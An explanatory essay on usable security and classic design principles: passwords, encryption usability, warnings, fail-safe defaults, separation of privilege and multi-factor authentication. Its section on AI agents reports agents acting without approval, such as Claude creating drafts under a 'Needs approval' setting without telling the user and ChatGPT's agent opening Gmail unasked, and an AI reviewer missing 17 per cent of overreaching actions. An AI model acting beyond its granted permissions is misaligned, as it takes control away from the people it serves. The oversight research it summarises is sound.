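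Security departments tended to regard such people as careless and told them as little as possible. Adams and Sasse thought this made matters worse, because staff who did not know how attackers guess passwords had to make up their own ideas of a good one. One employee thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to know it. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people took good care of their own passwords. The sample was too small and self-selected to show how common each habit was, but the interviews explain why sensible people broke the rules.

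The best-known experiment in the field appeared the same year. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with an attractive interface for its time. PGP gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

Twelve people took part, all experienced with email but not with this kind of encryption. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. The researchers answered email as the colleagues and told participants when a message arrived unreadable or unprotected.

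Only four of the twelve succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed the program had encrypted it for him. One participant never worked out how to encrypt. Of the other eleven, seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the colleagues could not read it.

The pictures of keys and padlocks probably contributed to that last mistake. An ordinary key both locks and unlocks, so the pictures gave the wrong idea of how PGP works. The buttons were easy to press, and the failure was mostly in the second part of the principle.

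Whitten and Tygar concluded that ordinary interface design was not enough for security, because people want to send email, not manage keys, and nobody can undo the exposure of a secret. The data-entry team's success with ordinary methods suggests that this conclusion is too general, although that team was not asking the public to learn a new concept quickly. The twelve beginners in Whitten and Tygar's test were also too few to estimate how many people would fail, and one colleague's older type of key made the task harder.

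The difficulty persisted after PGP 5.0. In 2015 researchers asked pairs of people to exchange encrypted messages using Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that runs in the browser. Nine of the ten pairs failed, and according to BuzzFeed News only one of those nine managed to exchange public keys.

### Permission requests and browser warnings

When someone installed an app, early Android phones listed the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 per cent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

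Those figures describe a screen that people had to pass to get an app they had already chosen. Browser warnings also interrupt people, but they appear less often and concern a specific danger. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt recorded how users responded to more than 25 million of these warnings in May and June 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
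|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be an imitation meant to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back most of the time in five of the six cases, so people do not ignore all warnings. The large difference between the browsers in the last row has several possible causes. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It could also remember a user's decision about a site permanently, while Chrome asked again, so Chrome's figure includes people repeatedly dismissing a warning about a site they trusted. When Chrome's developers later tried a warning that looked like Firefox's, it closed only part of the gap.

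In 2015 Felt and other Google researchers reported on a new design for that warning. By their own account, they failed to make people understand the threat. But they also made the safe choice a bright button and hid the way to continue behind a small link, which led nearly 30 per cent more of all users to stay away from the site.

### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that users who reject security advice are often making a sound economic choice. One example was the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a site to steal passwords. He valued people's time at $14.50 an hour, twice the American minimum wage, and counted 180 million adults online in the United States.

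A precaution that takes one minute a day takes about 6.1 hours a year. At $14.50 an hour, that would cost 180 million people roughly $15.9 billion a year in time. Herley put direct losses from phishing at about $60 million a year, so the precaution would cost about 265 times as much as those losses.

He also worked out how much effort would be worthwhile for users. If 0.37 per cent of users fall victim each year and each spends 10 hours dealing with the consequences, the average loss is 0.0037 × 10 hours, or 133 seconds per user per year. Even advice that prevented every case would be worth following only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

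Losses are low partly because many people take care, but losses without any care would have to be hundreds of times higher to justify this particular advice. A stronger objection to Herley's argument is that the victim often does not bear the whole loss. An employee who gives away a password may let an attacker into the entire company, and the average loss to a consumer is a poor measure of that harm. Herley knew that some harm falls on others, but he argued that advice which ignores the effort it demands of users will not persuade them to prevent that harm.

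It is also doubtful that people reject advice because they have made such calculations. Elissa Redmiles and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simulated bank account, real money and an optional extra login step. They told participants the risk of losing the money and measured how long the step took. Slightly more than half made the choice that was best for them, and more did so when the risk was higher. Herley's argument is therefore better at showing which advice takes too much time or effort than at explaining how users decide. It hardly applies to precautions that take no time.

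### What changed in practice

Password rules slowly caught up with the research. Many organisations had followed guidance Bill Burr wrote in 2003 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which encouraged regular password changes and mixtures of letters, digits and symbols. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang and colleagues tested how well regular changes worked, using passwords from thousands of old university accounts. Knowing a user's previous password, they could work out the next one within seconds for 41 per cent of accounts. Burr said in 2017 he regretted much of his advice.

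That year NIST told services that they should not require symbols or periodic changes. The August 2025 revision prohibited both requirements, leaving users with fewer rules to remember, although a service must still force a change after evidence of a compromise. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only thing protecting the account, or 8 if the login also requires something else. Services must do more of the checking themselves, rejecting passwords that are common or known from earlier thefts, and they must let people use password managers.

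Encryption spread once people no longer had to switch it on. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting messages for its over one billion users, who did not have to find anyone's key. On the web, Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, so site owners no longer had to buy and install them by hand. According to Let's Encrypt, the share of pages that browsers loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020. Browser makers were also pressing sites to encrypt at the time, so the free certificates were not the only cause of the rise.

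Passkeys do something similar for logging in. The user unlocks the phone or computer as usual, and the device proves to the site that it holds a secret key. The user doesn't have to invent a password, and the device rather than the user checks that the site is the right one. Google reported in 2023 that signing in took 14.9 seconds on average with a passkey and 30.4 seconds with a password. People who lose a device or switch to one from another maker can still find passkeys confusing.

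All these successes took a decision away from the user, except Felt's redesigned warning, which made one answer much easier than the other. Someone else still has to make the decisions that users no longer make. WhatsApp's users, for example, rely on the company to hand out the right keys, and few ever compare keys to check.

A usable security tool does not have to automate everything. Researchers compared two versions of Private WebMail, a secure email tool, one that encrypted messages automatically and one that had users encrypt messages themselves. Users of the two versions understood the system equally well and were equally good at avoiding mistakes. Both versions managed the keys for users, which was probably the task worth automating.

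Whitten and Tygar had already recognized that software can encrypt every message automatically but cannot determine which files someone wants to share. Phones partly solve this by treating the user's ordinary actions as permission, an approach that Franziska Roesner and colleagues called user-driven access control in 2012. With the photo picker that Google added to Android in 2022, a user chooses a picture to send and the app receives only that picture. The user has to choose the picture anyway, so the phone needs no separate permission prompt.

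### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send email, edit files or use a browser on someone's behalf. The right permissions vary from person to person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a small travel service, and it would be too lax for someone who never wants to share passport details.

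In a survey published in July, Alexandra Michael and Roesner, one of the researchers behind user-driven access control, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial products mostly either asked the user repeatedly or let another AI model decide. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

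Some settings also misled users. Under "Needs approval", Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user. The only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder short of uninstalling the app. OpenAI's Codex was clearer because its automatic reviewer was off until the user turned it on, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

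The academic proposals had different weaknesses. Twelve tried to spare users effort, often by predicting what they would allow or by accepting rules in plain English. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The researchers could not examine the internal workings of the commercial products. These products also change quickly, so some of the faults they found may already be fixed.

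Michael and Roesner warn that people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much, but they did not measure how often users of agents approve requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Careful users would also approve 93 per cent if that many requests were harmless, so the figure does not establish fatigue, although it resembles the Android result. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many harmful requests people approve. Anthropic had earlier reported that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users may have learned to trust the agent, or got tired of being asked.

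Anthropic responded with an automatic mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. In the company's own test, this reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That rate is high for a safeguard, but nobody had tested how many of the same actions tired programmers would miss.

An agent can more easily ask for permission less often when it can do little harm. Anthropic found in its own use that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside those limits. Someone still has to choose the limits. Picking a photo shows exactly what a person wants to share, but telling an agent to organise a holiday does not specify which files, accounts or passport details it may use, and the person may not know until the agent asks.

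## Fail-safe defaults in commercial products

People who never set their own access limits keep the manufacturer's defaults, which should deny access according to the principle of fail-safe defaults. In 1974 Saltzer called a default of no permission "more fail-safe", which is presumably where the principle got its short name.

### Which way a mistake fails

In the salary file example, someone mistakenly left off the list of permitted readers soon complains, while someone mistakenly left off the list of forbidden readers does not.

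A firewall, which filters network traffic, can be set up either way. It sorts traffic by port, a number that identifies the program a message is meant for. Suppose a small company's server runs a website and a mail service for the public, and a database and file sharing for its staff. The administrator forgets one rule in each version:

| | List of what is allowed | List of what is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
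| First rule | Allow port 443 (website) | Refuse port 445 (file sharing) |
| Forgotten rule | Allow port 25 (mail) | Refuse port 27017 (database) |
| Last rule | Refuse everything else | Allow everything else |
| Result | Mail from outside stops arriving | Anyone on the internet can reach the database |
| Who notices | The staff, probably that day | Perhaps nobody, because everything works |

When the company installs a new program, the first version blocks outsiders from reaching it until someone adds a rule for it, while the second lets them reach it immediately.

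Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle of fail-safe defaults to a mechanism's code as well as its settings. An early Unix program violated the principle in its code by giving a user root access when it could not open the password file.

The argument for denying by default covers only forgotten entries. If an administrator adds an unnecessary rule allowing traffic, or responds to the complaint about mail by allowing every port, a default-deny firewall fails as silently as a default-allow one. Complaints help reveal mistakes, but they also tempt people to turn the protection off.

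### Three meanings of a safe default

"Safe default" can mean that a system denies whatever its rules do not allow, that a product ships with secure settings, or that a product behaves safely when part of it fails. Smith treats "deny by default" as a narrower version of the 1975 principle. He thinks the principle's original wording also suits safety and control systems.

The firewall in the original Windows XP, released in 2001, had only the first of these properties. It refused incoming connections the user had not requested, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. Even when the firewall was on, Windows started networking before it, so attacks could get through during startup. In *Worms versus Bots*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Donald Smith (2004) pointed out that Microsoft's next major update would close this gap with a basic filter that ran during startup.

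Refusing access can conflict with safety. Locksmiths call an electronic lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power fails and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A records room may need a fail-secure lock, but on an escape route one could trap people in a fire. Smith's example of a fail-safe default is the back door of a shop, which is always locked from outside but has a panic lock that opens it from inside. The door can provide both security and escape because thieves and people fleeing a fire are on opposite sides of it.

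Saltzer and Schroeder counted keeping out people entitled to use a computer as a security failure, so refusing access is not automatically safe. If a hospital's login service fails, the records system cannot tell a doctor from an intruder. Refusing everyone keeps the records private, but a doctor who cannot read them may give a patient the wrong drug. Many hospitals therefore provide "break-glass" access, which opens a record at once and logs the event for later review. The CrowdStrike outage also showed how a failed security product can stop the work it was meant to protect.

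### Windows and the firewall that was off

Windows 2000 had an "everything on" default, according to OODA Loop's *Windows Server 2003* (2003). Microsoft assumed customers would turn off whatever they did not need. The standard installation included a web server, with extensions that few people used and sample files that anonymous visitors could reach. In July 2001 the Code Red worm used a flaw in one of those extensions to infect about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Many of the computers' owners did not know they were running a web server. Sun's Solaris also started many services that its customers might not need.

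Bill Gates made security Microsoft's top priority in January 2002. The following year the company shipped Windows Server 2003 with the web server off and more than 20 services either off or running with fewer privileges, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Delivers Higher Level of Security Without Compromising Functionality*.

Michael Howard, who worked in Microsoft's security group, tried to measure how exposed different versions of Windows were to attack in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003). He counted 17 kinds of feature that attackers might target, such as open network connections and services running with full privileges, and weighted each from 0.1 to 1 by how dangerous it was. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half. Windows XP scored 189.5 with its firewall off and 124.4 with it on. The scores measure how much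 there is to attack, not how many flaws there are, and Howard warned that a company could design a product to manipulate them.

A flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2004 is better evidence, because the same faulty code was in two products with different defaults. The flaw was in PCT, an old encryption protocol that hardly anyone still used. Howard explained in *Attack Surface* that Windows 2000 web servers with encryption had PCT on by default, so attackers could exploit the flaw. Windows Server 2003 had PCT off by default, so its customers were safe unless they had turned it on.

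Home computers were slower to change. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. The Blaster worm began exploiting the flaw 26 days later and infected more than 100,000 machines in its first week. The firewall in Windows XP would have blocked the worm, but it was off unless people switched it on.

Microsoft then decided to ship new copies of XP with the firewall on. In *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003), Steven Lipner, who had worked on Digital's VAX security kernel before joining Microsoft, said that leaving the firewall off was "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". His view was reasonable, because many programs of the time were not designed to work with a firewall. But Code Red had struck three months before XP went on sale, so Microsoft already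 knew that a worm could spread quickly through features that were on by default.

Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on for existing customers too. At first this broke home networks where one computer shared its files and printer with the others. Microsoft fixed this by opening the necessary ports only to computers on the same local network.

### What happened after Service Pack 2

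The security company Symantec counted over 30,000 bots (computers that an attacker secretly controls) a day in late July 2004 and fewer than 5,000 a day by the end of December, according to its *Internet Security Threat Report* (2005). Most of the drop came in mid-August, just as Microsoft was distributing the update, according to CRN's *Symantec*. The drop was concentrated on two ports, which the new firewall either blocked or opened only to the local network. The timing and the ports involved make the update a likely cause, although it contained many patches as well as the firewall.

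The number of bots then rose to an average of 10,352 a day in the first half of 2005, which Symantec attributed to attackers changing their methods. It fell to 9,163 in the second half, according to Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2006), which was still less than a third of the July 2004 level. These figures include only bots that Symantec could detect. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, thought in 2005 that attackers might control as many as a million machines.

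Microsoft had its own figures from a tool that removed malicious software from customers' computers. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reported that, after Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, computers with Service Pack 2 accounted for 3 per cent of the removals and the two earlier releases of XP together accounted for 63 per cent. On average, each earlier release had about ten times the rate of Service Pack 2. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, did not attribute the whole difference to the update, because people who installed it were also more likely to receive patches automatically and perhaps to avoid risky behaviour. Neither set of figures separates the effect of the firewall from that of the other changes.

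The new default also didn't protect people who never installed the update. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, the researcher Jose Nazario blamed the worm's survival partly on the many computers still running the original XP.

### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

A device that requires a password denies access by default, but this offers little protection if every device of that model ships with the same password. In 2016 criminals exploited such passwords with Mirai, a program that searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried to log in using a list of just 62 combinations of user name and password.

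Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts its peak at 600,000. Its operators used the devices to flood other companies' servers with traffic. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than a terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October an attack on Dyn, which helped browsers find websites, made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people.

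Some owners could not have fixed the problem, because on certain cameras changing the password on the settings page did not change a second password used for remote logins. By the end of February 2017 the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000, too soon for safer factory settings to explain much of the drop. No one appears to have published a measurement of infections before and after manufacturers stopped using shared passwords.

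### Exposed databases

MongoDB, a popular database program, used to accept connections by default from any computer that could reach it, without asking for a password. Developers could start work immediately, but if they installed it on a server with no firewall, anyone on the internet could read or delete their data.

MongoDB restricted its default network access in stages. From version 2.6, released in 2014, its official packages for the main Linux distributions accepted connections only from the same machine by default. Version 3.6, released in late 2017, extended this default to every copy of the program. A developer who forgets to change the setting now finds out when other computers cannot connect.

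The 2014 change had little visible effect at first. In July 2015 John Matherly, who runs the search engine Shodan, found nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone could open, holding 595 terabytes in total, according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid*. Later that year he found another 5,000. Matherly suspected that cloud companies were offering old versions of MongoDB ready to install. In BetaNews' *Security researcher finds 685TB of unprotected MongoDB data*, he later added that people might be upgrading MongoDB but keeping their old configuration files.

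Around the start of 2017, attackers began wiping open databases and leaving ransom notes. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet in January and found that attackers had hit half of them, so at least 50 per cent had been open. ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the security company Flare could find more than 208,500 servers, of which only about 3,100, or 1.5 per cent, had no protection.

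The safer default probably helped, since the number of open servers fell by almost 90% while the number of visible ones nearly quadrupled. However, the two companies may have counted differently, and the attacks must have frightened many owners into acting. The default does not protect an owner who opens the database to the network and forgets to turn on passwords, which are still optional. Attackers had already hit nearly half of the 3,100.

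### Office macros and storage buckets

Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had used them to spread malware since the 1990s. Microsoft Office did not run macros automatically, but it displayed a button that ran them, and attackers wrote documents urging people to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. Microsoft introduced the change to a small group of customers in April, paused it in July after complaints and resumed it later that month.

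The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macros in email attachments fell by 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. The fall began before most customers had the new setting, probably because attackers reacted to the announcement. Over the same period, their use of disk images and other container files rose by 175 per cent. Windows marks files that come from the internet, but files inside a container often lost the mark. The figures show that the default forced attackers to change their methods, but they don't measure whether fewer people became victims.

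Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' files in "buckets", which have always been private unless the owner makes them public. Owners did this by mistake so often that leaks became routine. In 2017, for example, a political data firm exposed records on about 198 million American voters. Denying by default keeps files private when an owner forgets to set a permission, but it does not catch permissions granted by mistake.

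In 2018 Amazon introduced a setting that overrides any rule making a bucket public. Since April 2023 it has been on by default for all new buckets, so an owner who wants a public bucket must turn it off first. The change did not affect existing buckets. Amazon has not published figures on accidental exposure before and after the change.

### Why manufacturers left things open

Compatibility was one obstacle to fail-safe defaults. When Microsoft restricted the browser in Windows Server 2003, its own update service stopped working. According to Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*, people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break".

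Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about how mistakes fail also explains the commercial pressure against safe defaults. When a product wrongly refuses access, the customer notices and calls the manufacturer, but when it wrongly allows access, there may be no call. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras, and giving each its own password leads 3 per cent of buyers to call for help. At $10 a call, the company pays $30,000. If it uses one password for all the cameras and criminals use them to attack Dyn, Dyn and its customers bear the cost. The buyers may not notice, because an infected camera still works.

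Microsoft had more reason to change than a camera maker because Blaster harmed Microsoft's own customers, who knew its software was at fault. Manufacturers have little incentive to act when the harm falls on strangers, unless the law requires them to.

### What the law requires

Britain's product security regime has applied to most consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, and manufacturers may not number the passwords in an obvious sequence. They must also say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rules would have outlawed the passwords that Mirai used, but they do not require manufacturers to switch off unnecessary services, and they exempt most laptops and desktop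 computers.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and requires a "secure by default configuration". Manufacturers and business customers can agree on exceptions for custom-made products. The law took effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.
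- From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the design requirements, including the one on defaults. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the design requirements apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Devices with unsafe defaults could therefore stay in use for years after 2027, as the original Windows XP did after 2004.

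The United States has relied mainly on persuasion. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a "secure by design" campaign in 2023. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its voluntary pledge to show progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords. The pledge has no penalties, and two officials who led the campaign left the agency in April 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement that government software suppliers sign a standard statement about secure development, and let each agency set its own rules. California, however, has banned shared factory passwords on connected devices since 2020. Manufacturers that sell the same product worldwide may find it cheaper to use European settings everywhere, in which case American buyers would get them too.

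## Separation of privilege: from two-person control to multi-factor authentication

A unique password protects a camera only until someone else learns it. Separation of privilege requires a second, independent key or approval, so one stolen secret is not enough to gain access. Roger Needham pointed out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to any case where access depends on two or more conditions, and gave the example of a user who wants a file to change only if two people agree.

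### Two padlocks on a safe

A safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, one held by the customer and the other by the bank. A dishonest clerk cannot open the box alone, and neither can a thief who steals the customer's key.

The crews of the Titan II, an American nuclear missile in service from 1963, kept their launch keys and codes in a safe with two padlocks, one for each launch officer. To fire the missile, the officers had to operate two key switches at the same time, on consoles ten feet apart. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, who toured a preserved site in 2009, observed in *Notes from the No Lone Zone* that the padlocks were ordinary ones that a person could force with small tools. Ordinary screws held the console panels in place, so one officer could probably have bypassed both switches with a short piece of wire.

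The locks were adequate only because somebody else was there to notice anything wrong. Air Force rules forbade anyone to be alone anywhere except the kitchen, sleeping quarters and toilet. NIST's official definition of *two-person control* requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a colleague who turns a key whenever he is told to does not qualify.

Blaze saw another weakness in Titan officers working with the same partners for months or years, because close colleagues may share the same errors of judgement. The pairings presumably lasted because launching a missile took practised teamwork. Banks and casinos, by contrast, often rotate staff unpredictably, which makes it hard for two employees to plan a theft. The Air Force's current missiles need launch votes from two separate crews, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

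These arrangements guard against different dangers. Requiring two officers guards against one of them being bribed or losing his mind. Bank staff can't unlock a customer's box without the customer, even if all of them are dishonest, though they could drill it open. Requiring a password and a code from a phone protects a person against the theft of either, but doesn't stop that person from misusing the account. The similar term "privilege separation" refers to splitting a program such as OpenSSH into parts with different privileges, which is a different idea because no action needs two approvals.

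### The arithmetic of independent keys

If an attacker can defeat one key with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, and the two events are independent, the probability of defeating both is *p*₁ × *p*₂. If each probability is 0.01, the probability of defeating both is 0.0001, so requiring the second key makes a break-in a hundred times less likely.

Now suppose that something the keys have in common, such as a computer on which the owner uses both, lets the attacker defeat them together with probability *c*. The total becomes

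*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂.

With *c* = 0.005, this is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051, which is 51 times the figure for independent keys. The shared cause accounts for 98 per cent of the total. The table assumes that each key has a 0.01 probability of failing by itself.

| Keys required | No shared cause | Shared cause with *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
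| Three | 0.000001 | 0.0050 |

In the right-hand column, a second key cuts the risk by only about two-thirds, and a third key hardly matters. Making each of two keys ten times stronger would not help much either. The designer has to reduce *c*, which is hard to estimate because people often discover a shared cause only after an attacker has used it.

Requiring extra keys also locks out legitimate users more often. If two keys are each independently unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the owner is locked out about 2 per cent of the time.

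### Separation of duty in business

Accountants had divided work between people long before computers. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy, while businesses cared at least as much about integrity, meaning that nobody could falsify the records. Their paper led to a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail as the three bases of their integrity policy.

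A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved program that keeps the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by recording every payment in two places. Separation of duty assigns the steps of a transaction to different people. When a company buys something, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment. An employee who could do all three could order goods from a fictitious company and pay himself.

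Clark and Wilson wanted the system to record which user may run which program on which data, whereas an ordinary access control list leaves out the program. But a fixed table of these permissions cannot express some common rules. Suppose a clerk may prepare payment vouchers on some days and issue cheques on others, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared himself. Whether he may issue a cheque depends on who prepared its voucher, so the system has to record who carried out each step and check that record before allowing the next.

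Two employees can still conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested assigning people to steps at random, so that a conspirator could not count on getting the right partner. This only works in an organisation with enough staff. Smith listed separation of privilege, sometimes called "segregation of duties", as one of five of the 1975 principles still thriving in 2012.

### From one-time codes to security keys

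Most people use separation of privilege when they log in. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Two passwords don't count, because whatever reveals one is likely to reveal the other.

Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of one-time code. The user carried a printed list of passwords and crossed each one off after using it, so anyone who watched him type a password could not reuse it. Modern authenticator apps replace the list with a secret shared between the phone and the server. The phone and the server each calculate a short code from the secret and the current time, usually a new one every 30 seconds. Many services send a code by text message instead.

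With push approval, the server sends a request to an app on the user's phone, and the user taps a button to accept it instead of typing a code. An attacker who has the password can keep triggering requests until the user accepts one. Uber said this happened to one of its contractors in September 2022. Some apps now make the user enter a number shown on the login page, which prevents careless approvals.

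None of these methods stops a relayed login, in which the attacker passes everything between the victim and the real site. Suppose Jones follows a link to an imitation of his company's login page:

1. Jones types his name and password. The attacker's server immediately enters them on the real page.
2. The real site asks for a code or sends a request to Jones's phone. The fake page tells him to expect this.
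3. Jones types the code into the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it on within seconds. With a push approval, he simply taps the button, because he is in fact trying to log in. If the app wants a number, the fake page displays the one from the real page.
4. The real site accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in. The attacker now has it.

The code or approval proved that Jones had his phone, but he had to judge for himself whether he was connected to the right site.

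FIDO2, a set of standards that browsers adopted from about 2018, gives this job to the browser and a security key. The key may be a small USB device or a part of the phone or computer. When Jones registers it, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login:

1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the origin, the address of the site that Jones has actually opened.
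3. The security key signs the result with the private key for that site.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks the challenge and the origin.

If the attacker relays the real site's challenge to the fake page, the browser looks for a key registered to the fake address and finds none. Even if the security key signed the challenge, the signed data would contain the fake address, so the real site would reject it. The attacker cannot change the address without invalidating the signature.

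In the summer of 2022, criminals sent staff at two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, similar text messages with links to fake login pages. Some employees at both companies entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's systems but not into Cloudflare's, where every employee had a FIDO2 key.

Origin checks do not help once a user has logged in. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the session cookie, which works without either key. Many sites also let users who have lost their security key log in with a code sent by text message, and an attacker can choose that option too.

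### What Microsoft measured

The best-known large study of these methods is *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells the login service they examined. They studied accounts that employers and other institutions provide, which are generally worth more to an attacker than personal ones.

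Microsoft could not investigate every suspicious login among billions of accounts, so specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and decided whether an attacker had got in. To estimate the total number of compromises, the researchers used a method from epidemiology, where official counts often miss many cases. They estimated what share of all compromises the review had confirmed, then divided the number of confirmed cases by that share. For accounts with multi-factor authentication, the share was about 2.6 per cent, so 1,525 confirmed cases implied some 59,000 in total.

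| | With multi-factor authentication | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed compromises | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated compromises in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2 per cent. The study's other headline figure is that over 99.99 per cent of accounts with multi-factor authentication stayed secure. The reduction in risk is a better measure because almost 99 per cent of the accounts without it also stayed secure.

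Much of the estimated difference arises because the researchers multiplied the confirmed cases by about 39 for accounts with multi-factor authentication and by about 466 for those without. Using the same multiplier for both would still give a reduction of about 90 per cent, so the benefit is large even if the exact figure is doubtful. However, the comparison was observational, and organisations that require a second factor may also be more careful in other ways. The reviewers could also find only intrusions that had looked suspicious.

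The researchers also looked at 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords. In 7,861 cases, the account had multi-factor authentication and an attacker had definitely tried the password. The second factor failed in about 113 of these cases (1.44 per cent). Text messages failed in 1.66 per cent, codes from Microsoft's app in 0.99 per cent and push approvals in 0.97 per cent. The app's codes therefore failed about 41 per cent less often than text messages. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8 per cent less effective, which is less accurate because both methods stopped at least 98 per cent of the attacks.

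The study has no separate figure for FIDO2 keys, and its results depend on what attackers were doing in 2022. Most attackers who have a list of stolen passwords move on when a site requires more than a password. Those who want a particular account try harder. In a 2019 Google study that the researchers cite, extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76 per cent of targeted ones. Microsoft reported in 2024 that relayed logins had increased by 146 per cent in a year, so codes and push approvals may now protect less well than these figures suggest.

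### Is a passkey still two keys?

A passkey is a FIDO2 key that normally replaces the password instead of adding to it. NIST counts signing in with a passkey as multi-factor authentication because a thief needs both the phone and the fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks it.

In 1975, though, the point of having two keys was that different people, programs or organisations could look after them. With a passkey, one device holds the private key and also checks the user's fingerprint. The site receives a single signature and the device's statement that it has checked the user. Malicious software that controls the device may defeat both the key and the check. A thief who watches someone enter a PIN in a bar and then takes the phone may also have everything he needs. Apple responded to such thefts in January 2024 with an optional setting that requires a face or fingerprint to use saved passwords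 when the phone is away from familiar places. Many passkeys also sync between devices through an Apple or Google account, which gives an attacker another single target.

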